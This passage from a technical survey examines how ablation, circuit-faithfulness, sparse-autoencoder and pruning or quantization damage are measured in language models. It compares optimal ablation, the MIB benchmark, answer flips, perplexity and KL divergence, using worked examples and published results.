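Zhang and Nanda preferred logit difference, but they were testing whether single components help or harm an answer. A finished circuit is supposed to behave like the model, so doing better than the model is also an error.

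### Ablation with the best possible constant

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, tried to settle the choice of replacement value by asking how well the model could perform without a component. They replace its output with the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_x\left[D\big(M_a(x),\, M(x)\big)\right]$$

Here $M_a$ is the model with the component fixed at $a$, and $D$ measures how far its predictions are from the intact model's. The reported results use KL divergence for $D$. The value $a^*$ is found by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

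They reason that an ablation deletes the information a component carried about the input and can also pass false information to later layers, which they call spoofing. If a head normally carries the name "Mary" and a resampled activation carries "Gary", the model loses the right name and also receives a wrong one. A constant carries no information about the particular input, so using the least harmful constant still deletes the component's information but reduces spoofing.

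Ablation with the optimal constant can't do more damage than zero, mean or resample ablation. Zero and the mean are both constants. Resampling draws a value at random, independently of the current input, so its expected damage is an average over constants, and the best constant does no more damage than that average.

Li and Janson measured the difference for the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. They included counterfactual ablation, which takes activations from the same sentence with different names.

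| Method | Damage under optimal ablation as a share of this method's, for the median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean ablation | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample ablation | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual ablation | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal ablation | 100% | 0.907 |

For half of the components, at least 89% of the damage from zero ablation was avoidable without giving the model any information about the input. Most heads have small effects on this task, so the median gives little information about the few components that matter most.

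Among circuits with 1,000 connections, the best under optimal ablation had 32% less damage than the best under counterfactual ablation, 62% less than under mean ablation and 88% less than under resample ablation. Circuits that researchers had found by hand also came closer to optimised ones under optimal ablation. An optimised circuit of the same size as the published indirect object circuit improved on it by only 29%, while under the other methods even smaller circuits improved on it by 84% to 85%. Li and Janson take this as a sign that spoofing had made the published circuits look worse than they are.

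That is plausible, but a tuned constant can carry information about the task in general. In the task with years, a constant that raised the logits of late endings such as 98 would help on nearly every prompt. Optimal ablation therefore measures the best possible performance, which is what Li and Janson ask about, but it may not show how the intact model uses the component.

### A benchmark for circuits

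*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), is an attempt to standardise these scores across four tasks and four language models, the largest being Llama-3.1 8B. It pairs each test prompt with a fixed counterfactual prompt and replaces all activations outside the circuit with those from the counterfactual. Its faithfulness score is the ratio $f$ defined earlier, where $m$ is the logit difference between the correct answers to the two prompts.

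They point out that researchers had used "faithfulness" both for how well a circuit performs and for how closely it matches the model. They therefore define two scores, with $C_k$ as the circuit that a method finds when it may keep a proportion $k$ of the connections:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right|dk$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when a method finds components that help with the task, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) measures departure from the model in either direction, so 0 is best. If leaving out the negative heads raises $f$ to 1.2, CPR improves and CMD gets worse. Mueller and colleagues approximate both integrals by drawing straight lines between the results at ten values of $k$, from 0.001 to 1.

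The best method on average was a version of attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each connection from gradients instead of patching connections one at a time. With counterfactual activations, its CMD on the indirect object task was between 0.01 and 0.04 in all four models. On the harder set of school science questions, its CMD in Llama was 0.22. Random circuits scored between 0.68 and 0.75 across the benchmark.

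Small circuits have little effect on these scores because the integrals give equal weight to equal ranges of $k$. Circuits with less than 10% of the connections determine only a tenth of the score. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at 1% of the connections and everything from 2% upwards would have a CMD of about 0.014, which is close to the best results. In GPT-2 small, 1% is about 320 connections, far more than the 68 that ACDC kept for the task with years. Comparing methods on circuits small enough for a person to study requires the values of $f$ at those sizes.

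The choice of replacement values also affected scores on this benchmark. In GPT-2 small, a simpler form of attribution patching had a CMD of 0.03 on the indirect object task when the circuit search used counterfactual activations, 0.29 when it used means and 0.30 when it used optimal constants. Mueller and colleagues expected this because they also evaluated the circuits with counterfactual activations. The comparison therefore doesn't show that optimal ablation is worse in general.

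Ratios can still be hard to interpret. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for one circuit in a small Pythia model and 0.07 for another in a Gemma model. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026), which traces refusal and sycophancy, leaves scores above 100% unclipped so that readers can see any overshoot. It calls a circuit faithful if it recovers at least 85% of the difference between an original and a corrupted run. It also reports how much of that difference disappears when only the circuit is corrupted:

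$$N(C) = \frac{m(\text{original}) - m(C\text{ corrupted})}{m(\text{original}) - m(\text{corrupted})}$$

For one of two identical circuits running side by side, faithfulness would be 100% and $N$ would be 0%, which exposes the redundancy.

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) replaces the ratio with how often the circuit gives the same answer as the model from a list of candidates, including when the model is wrong. If a model is right 80% of the time, a circuit that is always right would agree with it only 80% of the time. This directly tests whether the circuit explains the model's errors, but it ignores changes that don't affect the top answer.

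### Loss recovered by sparse autoencoders

Researchers use a similar percentage to score sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that takes an activation vector $x$ from a language model and rewrites it as a sum of learned directions $d_i$:

$$\hat x = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The numbers $f_i(x)$ measure how strongly each feature is active, and training keeps most of them at zero for any input. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise. The reconstruction $\hat x$ is never perfect, so replacing $x$ with it in the model acts as a partial ablation that removes whatever the autoencoder failed to capture.

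*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) scores the damage by "loss recovered", which compares it with the damage from setting the whole activation to zero:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{reconstructed}} - L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

An autoencoder that always outputs zero scores 0%, and a perfect one scores 100%.

Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0 nats, which rises to 3.3 when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the original activations and to 10.0 when zeros replace them. Loss recovered is 6.7/7.0, or 95.7%, but the rise of 0.3 nats increases perplexity by 35%, from 20.1 to 27.1. The score is high mainly because zero ablation leaves the model little better than uniform guessing.

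| Baseline | Baseline loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 10.0 | 95.7% |
| Mean ablation | 4.0 | 70% |
| A better constant | 3.6 | 50% |

Every row uses the same reconstruction. Li and Janson's results suggest that the difference between baselines can be large in practice, although they measured single heads and MLP layers on one task. Percentages from different parts of a model aren't comparable either. If zeroing one MLP layer raises the loss by only 0.5 nats, a reconstruction of that layer that raises the loss by 0.3 nats recovers just 40%.

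*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports a score of 98.2% against zero ablation for an autoencoder with 16 million features, but proposes measuring instead how much training compute a language model would need to reach the same loss as the model with the reconstruction inserted. If each doubling of compute lowered the loss by 0.1 nats, a rise of 0.3 nats would be equivalent to using an eighth of the training compute. This gives a clearer sense of the damage than a percentage score does, but it requires a reliable estimate of how loss falls with compute.

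### KL divergence and current practice

Whichever baseline a study uses, loss recovered depends on the average loss, so improvements at some positions can cancel damage at others. If a reconstruction raises the loss by 0.5 nats at half of the positions and lowers it by 0.4 at the rest, loss recovered against the zero baseline of 10.0 is 99.3%. KL divergence doesn't allow this cancellation. If an autoencoder is meant to explain what the model computes, an accidental improvement is also an error, so KL divergence is the better measure. The change in loss is more relevant for judging how capable the model remains.

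The two measures often move together. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* found that both followed a smooth power law in reconstruction error as the autoencoders grew, with the number of active features held fixed. The choice between them may therefore matter less when comparing sizes of one design than when comparing different designs. Dividing KL divergence by its value under zero ablation would reintroduce the baseline problem, so it is best to report KL divergence in nats.

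Current practice is mixed. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) still uses loss recovered with a zero baseline. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for autoencoders, defines loss recovered the same way and also covers KL divergence. *SAEBench* treats the trade-off between sparsity and accurate reconstruction as a necessary but not sufficient test, because small gains don't necessarily produce more useful features.

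A stronger reason for caution is that an autoencoder can preserve a model's predictions well without having learned features that help to explain them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained autoencoders with versions in which part of the network stays frozen during training. By loss and KL divergence, the partly frozen versions did only modestly worse. One version, whose feature directions could move slightly, came close to fully trained autoencoders of a standard type and sometimes beat them. Mueller and colleagues also found that autoencoder features were no better than the ordinary dimensions of a model's activations for locating the variables in a known algorithm.

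## Perplexity, accuracy and generation after pruning

Pruning is ablation on a large scale. An engineer deletes many weights or whole layers to save memory and computation, hoping that the rest of the model will work as well as before. Researchers who remove a head to learn what it does are usually looking for a large effect, but the engineer wants no effect and so needs a measure that would detect one if it occurred.

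Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero anywhere in a matrix. N:M pruning keeps only N of every M consecutive weights, a regular pattern that some chips can use to speed up computation. Layer dropping removes whole attention or MLP layers. Studies of pruning often also cover quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits, and low-rank factorization, which replaces a matrix with the product of two thinner ones. These two methods don't remove components, but they also change the logits, so they raise the same measurement problems.

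### Lost facts and flat perplexity

By 2023, several papers claimed that pruning could remove 50–60% of a language model's weights with almost no rise in perplexity. In *Compressing LLMs*, Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues (2023) tested this claim on Vicuna, a family of chatbots fine-tuned from Meta's LLaMA models. They tried magnitude pruning, which deletes the smallest weights, and two newer methods, Wanda and SparseGPT, which also use a sample of text to decide what to delete. Perplexity did not vary significantly up to 45–60% compression. They then looked for the compression level at which each model's score on other tests fell more than 5% below the intact model's.

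| Task | Share of weights removed before the score fell by more than 5% |
|---|---|
| Answering factual questions from memory | 20–25% |
| Open-ended conversation | About 25% |
| MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in over 50 subjects | About 20–40% |
| Finding an answer in supplied documents | About 40% (7B model), 50% (13B model) |

Summaries of news articles also held up well, though less so for long ones. The pruned models seem to have lost stored facts sooner than the ability to use facts in the prompt. N:M pruning did worse, and no model stayed within the 5% limit on any of these tasks.

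The comparison is somewhat uneven, because Jaiswal and colleagues set a strict limit for the task scores and none for perplexity. A modest rise in perplexity can also matter more than it seems. If perplexity rises by 10%, the typical probability of a 20-token passage falls to 15% of its former value. Still, an engineer who relied on perplexity alone would have pruned these models well past the point where they began to lose factual knowledge.

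Jaiswal and colleagues also compared pruning a large model with using a smaller one. Vicuna-13B pruned to 7 billion parameters scored at best 46.3% on MMLU, while the intact Vicuna-7B scored 46.7%.

### Answers that change while accuracy holds

Accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, measured "flips", the share of questions on which compression changed a right answer to a wrong one or the reverse. Most of their tests used quantized chat models.

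| Model and compression | Test | Change in accuracy, in points | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 13B, 8-bit (GPTQ) | MMLU | +0.07 | 0.43% |
| Llama-2 13B, 4-bit (AWQ) | MMLU | −0.15 | 6.36% |
| Llama-2 70B, 4-bit (bitsandbytes) | MMLU | −0.78 | 5.65% |
| Llama-2 7B, 4-bit (bitsandbytes) | PIQA, on physical common sense | 0.00 | 6.09% |
| Llama-2 70B, 4-bit (bitsandbytes) | GSM8K, school arithmetic problems | +0.91 | 18.35% |

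On GSM8K, nearly one answer in five flipped between right and wrong, yet accuracy rose slightly. Pruning had a similar effect. As Dutta and colleagues removed more of the last layers of Llama-2 13B, flips on MMLU rose almost linearly, even before accuracy changed. Pruning with Wanda also steadily increased flips while accuracy barely changed.

It is odd that the gains and losses balance so well. A right answer can change to any of three wrong ones on MMLU, while a wrong answer has only one way to become right. The reason is that wrong answers change more often. Suppose the model is right on a share $c$ of questions, that compression changes a share $\alpha$ of its right answers and $\beta$ of its wrong ones, and that a share $\lambda$ of the changed wrong answers become right. Accuracy stays the same when

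$$c\,\alpha = (1-c)\,\beta\,\lambda$$

For the 4-bit AWQ version of Llama-2 13B, $c$ is 53.5%, $\alpha$ is 6.0% and $\beta$ is 14.6%. The published counts imply that $\lambda$ is about 46%, well above the one in three expected by chance. Both sides of the equation then come to about 3% of all questions.

Wrong answers change more often because their lead over the runner-up is smaller, so a small disturbance is more likely to reverse it. In the intact Llama-2 13B, the favoured option led by an average of 72 percentage points when it was correct and 43.5 points when it was wrong.

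This also suggests that flips overstate the loss of ability. A model that gives two options nearly equal probability may switch from one to the other without having lost any knowledge. Dutta and colleagues accept that flips are only a warning and might not lead to visible harm. They argue that users still have reason to care about any change in behaviour, because a compressed model is supposed to be a drop-in replacement. On MMLU, the rank correlation between flips and KL divergence from the intact model was 0.981 across models and methods.

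The link between flips and the quality of free-form text is less certain. Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4 grade replies to 80 two-turn prompts on a ten-point scale. Llama-2 70B's score fell from 7.43 to 7.02 with 4-bit bitsandbytes compression. Llama-2 13B's score rose from 6.52 to 6.86 under an 8-bit method that flipped 8.65% of its MMLU answers. Dutta and colleagues attribute such gains to noise in GPT-4's grading, which is plausible, but the same noise could account for some of the losses.

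### Does symmetric noise leave perplexity unchanged?

Dutta and colleagues extend their argument from accuracy to perplexity. They found that quantization changed the log-probability of each actual next token by amounts that were roughly symmetric around zero. Perplexity depends on the average log-probability, so they reason that any amount of symmetric noise would leave it unchanged. To show this, they added Gaussian noise to the log-probabilities of Llama-2 13B. Perplexity stayed at 5.70 however much noise they added, while the KL divergence rose to 5.67 nats.

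The argument holds only if nobody normalises the result. Let $\varepsilon_v$ be independent noise with a mean of zero, added to the log-probability of each token $v$. The noisy value for the actual next token $y$ is $\log p_y + \varepsilon_y$, and its average is indeed still $\log p_y$. But the noisy values no longer correspond to probabilities that sum to one. A softmax restores the sum, and the change in loss is then

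$$\Delta L = \log\sum_v p_v e^{\varepsilon_v} - \varepsilon_y$$

The last term averages to zero. The first term, the change in the log-normaliser, has a positive average whenever at least two tokens have nonzero probability, because the log-normaliser is a convex function of the logits.

For example, suppose two tokens each have a probability of 50%, and noise independently moves each logit up or down by 1 with equal chance. Half the time both logits move the same way and the probabilities don't change. Otherwise the correct token ends at either 88%, which lowers the loss by 0.57 nats, or 12%, which raises it by 1.43 nats. On average, the loss rises by 0.22 nats.

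The expected KL divergence is the same quantity, because KL divergence is the change in the log-normaliser minus $\sum_v p_v\varepsilon_v$, and that sum also averages to zero. Noise unrelated to the text therefore raises the loss and the KL divergence by the same amount on average. If the two columns in Dutta and colleagues' results cover the same text, we can work out what the perplexities should have been.

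| Standard deviation of the noise | Reported perplexity | Reported KL divergence | Perplexity after normalising | Actual next token ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.70 | 0 | 5.70 | 61.3% |
| 1 | 5.70 | 0.20 | 7.0 | 58.2% |
| 3 | 5.70 | 1.86 | 37 | 42.5% |
| 5 | 5.70 | 5.67 | 1,650 | 21.5% |

The reported KL values must come from normalised distributions, since they would otherwise average zero, but the reported perplexities were evidently computed without normalising. A properly computed perplexity would have shown the damage as clearly as KL divergence did.

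Weak noise could explain why the changes in real quantized models looked symmetric, because its effects are almost symmetric. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the loss on single tokens scatters by up to about 0.1 nats in both directions, but its mean rises by at most 0.005 nats. That rise is too small to make the changes look asymmetric on a plot, and it would increase the perplexity in that experiment only from 4.57 to about 4.59. The KL divergence would be as small as the rise in mean loss.

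Dutta and colleagues are right that perplexity can stay flat while the output distribution changes. This requires compression to move the model's probabilities towards the true frequencies by enough to cancel the KL term, which is possible when a chat model is badly calibrated. Random noise doesn't produce this shift, and Dutta and colleagues say they aren't sure that noise accurately represents compression.

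### Dropping layers from Mistral

Pruning can create a much wider gap than quantization between a model's scores on multiple-choice questions and its scores on written answers. In *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed either eight attention layers or eight MLP layers from Mistral-7B-Instruct without retraining the remaining layers. They tested the pruned models on five multiple-choice benchmarks and five that require written answers. They also pruned E5-Mistral, a version of Mistral that produces vectors for document search.

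| | Intact | 8 attention layers dropped | 8 MLP layers dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7.1 billion | 6.8 billion | 5.7 billion |
| Multiple-choice average | 69.3 | 69.8 | 64.3 |
| Generation average | 22.3 | 13.2 | 0.8 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic problems) | 48.4 | 36.2 | 0.0 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 13.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| NQ-Open (factual questions) | 27.9 | 20.9 | 2.0 |
| Document search average (E5-Mistral) | 58.9 | 53.4 | 56.8 |

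(The five generation scores without the attention layers average 13.4 rather than the printed 13.2, which makes no difference to the argument.)

Dropping the attention layers slightly raised the multiple-choice average and cut the generation average by about 40%. Dropping the MLP layers left less than 4% of the generation score, but the model still got 64.3% on multiple choice. Random answers would average 40% on these five benchmarks, and the model kept 83% of its original margin above that level.

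The eight MLP layers held about 20% of the parameters and the eight attention layers about 4%, so the results don't show that attention matters less when the same number of parameters is removed. In document search, removing the attention layers even did more harm than removing the MLP layers.

Removing individual weights has a similar effect. He and colleagues used Wanda to remove half the weights of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba model, in unstructured and N:M patterns. The model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how a passage continues, fell far less than its GSM8K score. Pruning with SparseGPT produced the same contrast.

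### Do the logits survive pruning?

He et al. explain the contrast by following a disturbance from the hidden vector in the residual stream to the logits and then the probabilities. They dropped one layer of Qwen-2.5-7B at a time, keeping the text and all other layers the same. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, to compare the hidden vector after that layer with and without the drop. They then converted both versions to logits and probabilities and compared those the same way.

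Similarity stayed high for the hidden vectors and the logits, except at the first and last layers, but fluctuated widely for the probabilities. He et al. conclude that the logits are robust to pruning and that the softmax amplifies the remaining error. Search uses hidden vectors and multiple choice uses a few logits, so both should still work after pruning, while generation depends on the probabilities.

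Two approximations for small changes support this account. If $\Delta z$ is the change in the logits and $\Delta z_\perp$ is the part of it at right angles to $z$, then

$$1 - \cos(z,\, z+\Delta z) \approx \frac{\lVert\Delta z_\perp\rVert^2}{2\lVert z\rVert^2}$$

For the probabilities, with the softmax at its usual setting (a temperature of 1),

$$1 - \cos(p,\, q) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Var}_r(\Delta z), \qquad r_v = \frac{p_v^2}{\sum_j p_j^2}$$

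He and colleagues also derive a variance approximation for KL divergence, which matched the measured divergences well. The second formula closely resembles this approximation and differs only in that its weights $r_v$ favour likely tokens even more strongly.

The formulas are sound, but they show why high cosine similarity between logits is weak evidence of robustness. The first formula divides the change by the size of the whole logit vector, which includes any offset that all the logits share. Such an offset affects cosine similarity but not the softmax output. For example, pruning might swap the logits of the top two tokens in a hypothetical four-token vocabulary.

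| | Intact logits | Pruned logits | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the mean removed | 3, 0, −1, −2 | 0, 3, −1, −2 | 0.36 |
| As first given | 5, 2, 1, 0 | 2, 5, 1, 0 | 0.70 |
| With 20 added to each | 25, 22, 21, 20 | 22, 25, 21, 20 | 0.995 |

The probabilities are the same in every row. The first token's probability falls from 93% to 5%, and the model gives a different answer. Conversely, doubling every logit leaves the cosine similarity at 1 but raises the first token's probability from 93% to 99.7%.

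A large vocabulary hides such changes from cosine similarity even without an offset. Suppose 150,000 logits, about as many as Qwen has, average zero with a standard deviation of 2, and the top two tokens have logits of 18 and 15. Swapping those two logits changes the predicted token, but the cosine similarity between the original and swapped vectors is still 0.99998, because almost all the entries belong to tokens that the model would never choose.

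He et al. compute the similarity without subtracting the mean from the logits. They also find that the part of the change orthogonal to the original vector is relatively smaller for logits than for hidden vectors. They interpret this as stability, but a large offset shared by all the logits would also produce it. Recomputing the similarity with centred logits would remove the offset, and the variance of $\Delta z$ among plausible tokens would be an even better measure. He et al. plot that variance and describe it as substantial, which suggests that the logits had already changed before the softmax in a way that affects the output probabilities.

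The softmax can't add damage, because the probabilities are a fixed function of the logits. The two stages differ mostly in how the change is measured. For the logits, the change is measured relative to the length of the whole vector, and all tokens count equally. For the probabilities, the measure depends on absolute changes to a few likely tokens.

### Why multiple-choice scores can survive

A simpler part of the explanation is that the usual multiple-choice scoring method only compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D with one another, even if the model would have written something different. He and colleagues looked at these probabilities in Qwen-2.5-7B with eight attention layers removed. In most cases the letters weren't among the model's most likely next tokens, but their order often survived the pruning.

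He and colleagues add that probabilities change less in this tail of the distribution. That is almost inevitable in absolute terms, because halving a probability of 0.1% changes it by 0.05 percentage points, while halving one of 50% changes it by 25, although the logit changes can be equally large. The four letters also kept their order, which is more useful to know because it implies that pruning moved their logits by similar amounts or that the gaps between them were wide.

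A model can thus keep its exam score after losing the ability to write a sentence. This pruned Qwen model was asked how many clips Natalia sold if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May. It produced a few words about someone called Alicia and then a string of digits and symbols. With eight MLP layers removed instead, it repeated "and your" over and over. It answered correctly when He and colleagues removed only four layers of either kind.

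### Errors that build up over many tokens

Generation also differs from multiple choice and perplexity because the model has to continue from its own output, including any mistakes. When researchers compute perplexity, they give the model the true preceding text at every position, so a mistake at one token doesn't affect the next. If pruning gives a model a 1% chance per token of an error from which it can't recover, it will still finish 95% of five-token answers without one, but only 37% of 100-token answers. A measure that scores each token separately would show a loss of only 1%.

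He and colleagues describe two sources of error when a pruned model generates text. The missing layers directly disturb each new prediction. Errors also carry over from earlier tokens, because attention heads keep reading those tokens' disturbed vectors from memory and because the pruned model's text soon differs from the intact model's. In their test, the two models' outputs were much more alike at the first token than at later ones.

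That last result probably exaggerates the damage. Once two models have written different words, they are making predictions for different texts. In the clip problem, the intact model began "Natalia sold 48 clips in April" and ended the sentence, while the version with four attention layers removed went on with "and half as many in May". Both reached the right total of 72, but a token-by-token comparison would show low similarity from that point on. Giving both models the same text, as He and colleagues did when they dropped single layers, would separate real damage from a difference in wording.

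The Mistral scores also suggest that accumulation doesn't fully explain the drop. Without the attention layers, the GSM8K and NQ-Open scores each fell by about 25%, although a GSM8K solution takes several sentences and an NQ-Open answer only a few words. Without the MLP layers, the NQ-Open score fell from 27.9 to 2.0, so much of that damage must occur within the first few tokens.

GSM8K differs from the multiple-choice benchmarks in subject and difficulty as well as answer length, so a fairer test would use the same questions in every format. For each question, the pruned model could choose among four candidate answers, write its own solution, and predict each token of a correct solution given the correct preceding tokens. If it failed only when writing its own solutions, the likely cause would be errors accumulating as it generates text.

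### When perplexity predicts a task score

Perplexity often correlates with task accuracy, although it can't be used to tell which tasks a model can no longer do. In *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics*, Xu compressed Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models of 270 million to 27 billion parameters by low-rank factorization and measured how perplexity correlated with accuracy on six benchmarks.

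| Benchmark | Correlation with perplexity | How the benchmark scores an answer |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.77 | Probability of the whole option |
| PIQA | 0.75 | Probability of the whole option |
| ARC-Easy | 0.68 | Probability of the whole option |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.62 | Probability of the whole option |
| WinoGrande | 0.45 | Probability of the whole option |
| BoolQ | 0.20 | One token, yes or no |

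In a linear fit, perplexity would explain about 59% of the variation in HellaSwag accuracy and 4% of the variation in BoolQ accuracy. Xu gives three reasons for the difference. First, scoring a whole option adds up the same token losses that make up perplexity, while BoolQ scoring uses only one token. Second, WinoGrande excludes questions that a model could answer from surface word statistics, which weakens any link with fluency. Third, some tasks, such as choosing a natural continuation, are close to text prediction, while in tasks that test truth, a false answer can be as fluent as a true one.

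These reasons are sensible, but six benchmarks are too few to separate their effects. BoolQ is the only one with single-token scoring, and it also tests reading comprehension. HellaSwag's questions were also filtered against language models, yet it has the highest correlation. Xu didn't test pruning, so the exact figures may not apply to pruned models.

*Damage Predicts Recovery* (Ye, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested pruned and quantized models on financial tasks. It compressed Llama-3.1-8B in six ways: four kinds of quantization and two kinds of pruning, SparseGPT with half the weights removed and Wanda in a 4:8 pattern. Perplexity on Wikipedia text put the six models in the same order as their average loss on classification tasks, such as judging whether a sentence about a company is positive, but not for numerical questions about financial reports. The model compressed with GPTQ had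 better perplexity than the one compressed with AWQ but did worse on the numerical questions.

Pruning cut accuracy on numerical questions by over 40 points. The model pruned with Wanda lost most of its ability to answer these questions but kept much more of its ability to classify, a difference that a single perplexity value can't show. The most damaged pruned model also reached the 2,048-token limit without finishing in about 45% of its answers, while intact models usually did so in fewer than 4%. Ye and colleagues inspected these answers and found repetition and wandering rather than good solutions cut short.

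Ye and colleagues scored the classification tasks by the probabilities of the labels but had the model write out its numerical answers, so the kind of task and the scoring method changed together, as in the Mistral experiment. Some of the difference between the two kinds of task may therefore come from generation rather than arithmetic.

The choice of text may also have favoured GPTQ. Most compression methods use a small sample of text to decide how to round or delete weights, and in this comparison the sample came from Wikipedia, like the text used to measure perplexity. GPTQ uses the sample to adjust the rounded weights, while AWQ uses it only to set scaling factors, so GPTQ had more opportunity to fit Wikipedia. When Ye and colleagues replaced the sample with an equal amount of text from financial tasks, the pruned models regained much of their lost performance. General web text brought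 no consistent gain. Perplexity on solved financial problems might have predicted the numerical scores better than perplexity on Wikipedia did.

### Choosing which layers to keep

Perplexity should be a better guide for choosing among many versions of one model. *Understanding Layer Patching in Model Size Interpolation* studies such a choice in a procedure that works like pruning in reverse. The procedure starts with a small student model trained to imitate a larger teacher, in which each layer replaces a block of teacher layers. Putting some of those blocks back produces models of intermediate size without further training.

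The layer-patching study shows that the order of restoring blocks matters a great deal, and that with an arbitrary order the model can even get worse as blocks are added. With 16 blocks there are 65,534 possible intermediate models, too many to test, so the study proposes a greedy method. At each step, the method adds the block that brings the model's predictions closest to the teacher's by KL divergence, which takes at most 136 evaluations in total. The study summarises each order by the perplexity of its intermediate models, and the greedy method often came close to the best order tested.

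We would expect the two measures to agree. If the teacher had generated the test text, each candidate's expected loss would be its KL divergence from the teacher plus the teacher's entropy. That entropy is the same for all candidates, so both measures would rank them in the same order. Ordinary text comes from people, but if the teacher predicts it well, the two orders should still be similar. The same reasoning applies to an engineer deciding which layers to drop from a single model.

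This is consistent with the failures on facts and arithmetic. KL divergence averaged over ordinary text would largely miss those failures too, since few tokens on a page of Wikipedia depend on the ability to calculate a company's profit margin. To test whether a pruned model can still do that, an engineer has to use text or questions that require it.

Perplexity also reliably reveals severe damage, even from a tiny deletion. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that removing a single parameter can raise a model's perplexity by three orders of magnitude and reduce its accuracy on standard benchmarks to the level of guessing. They call such a parameter a super weight and trace its importance to the exceptionally large activation it produces. Removing about 7,000 other unusually large weights, some larger than the super weight, lowered accuracy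 by no more than a few points. The number of weights removed is therefore a poor guide to the damage, but perplexity on even a short passage would reveal the loss of a super weight.
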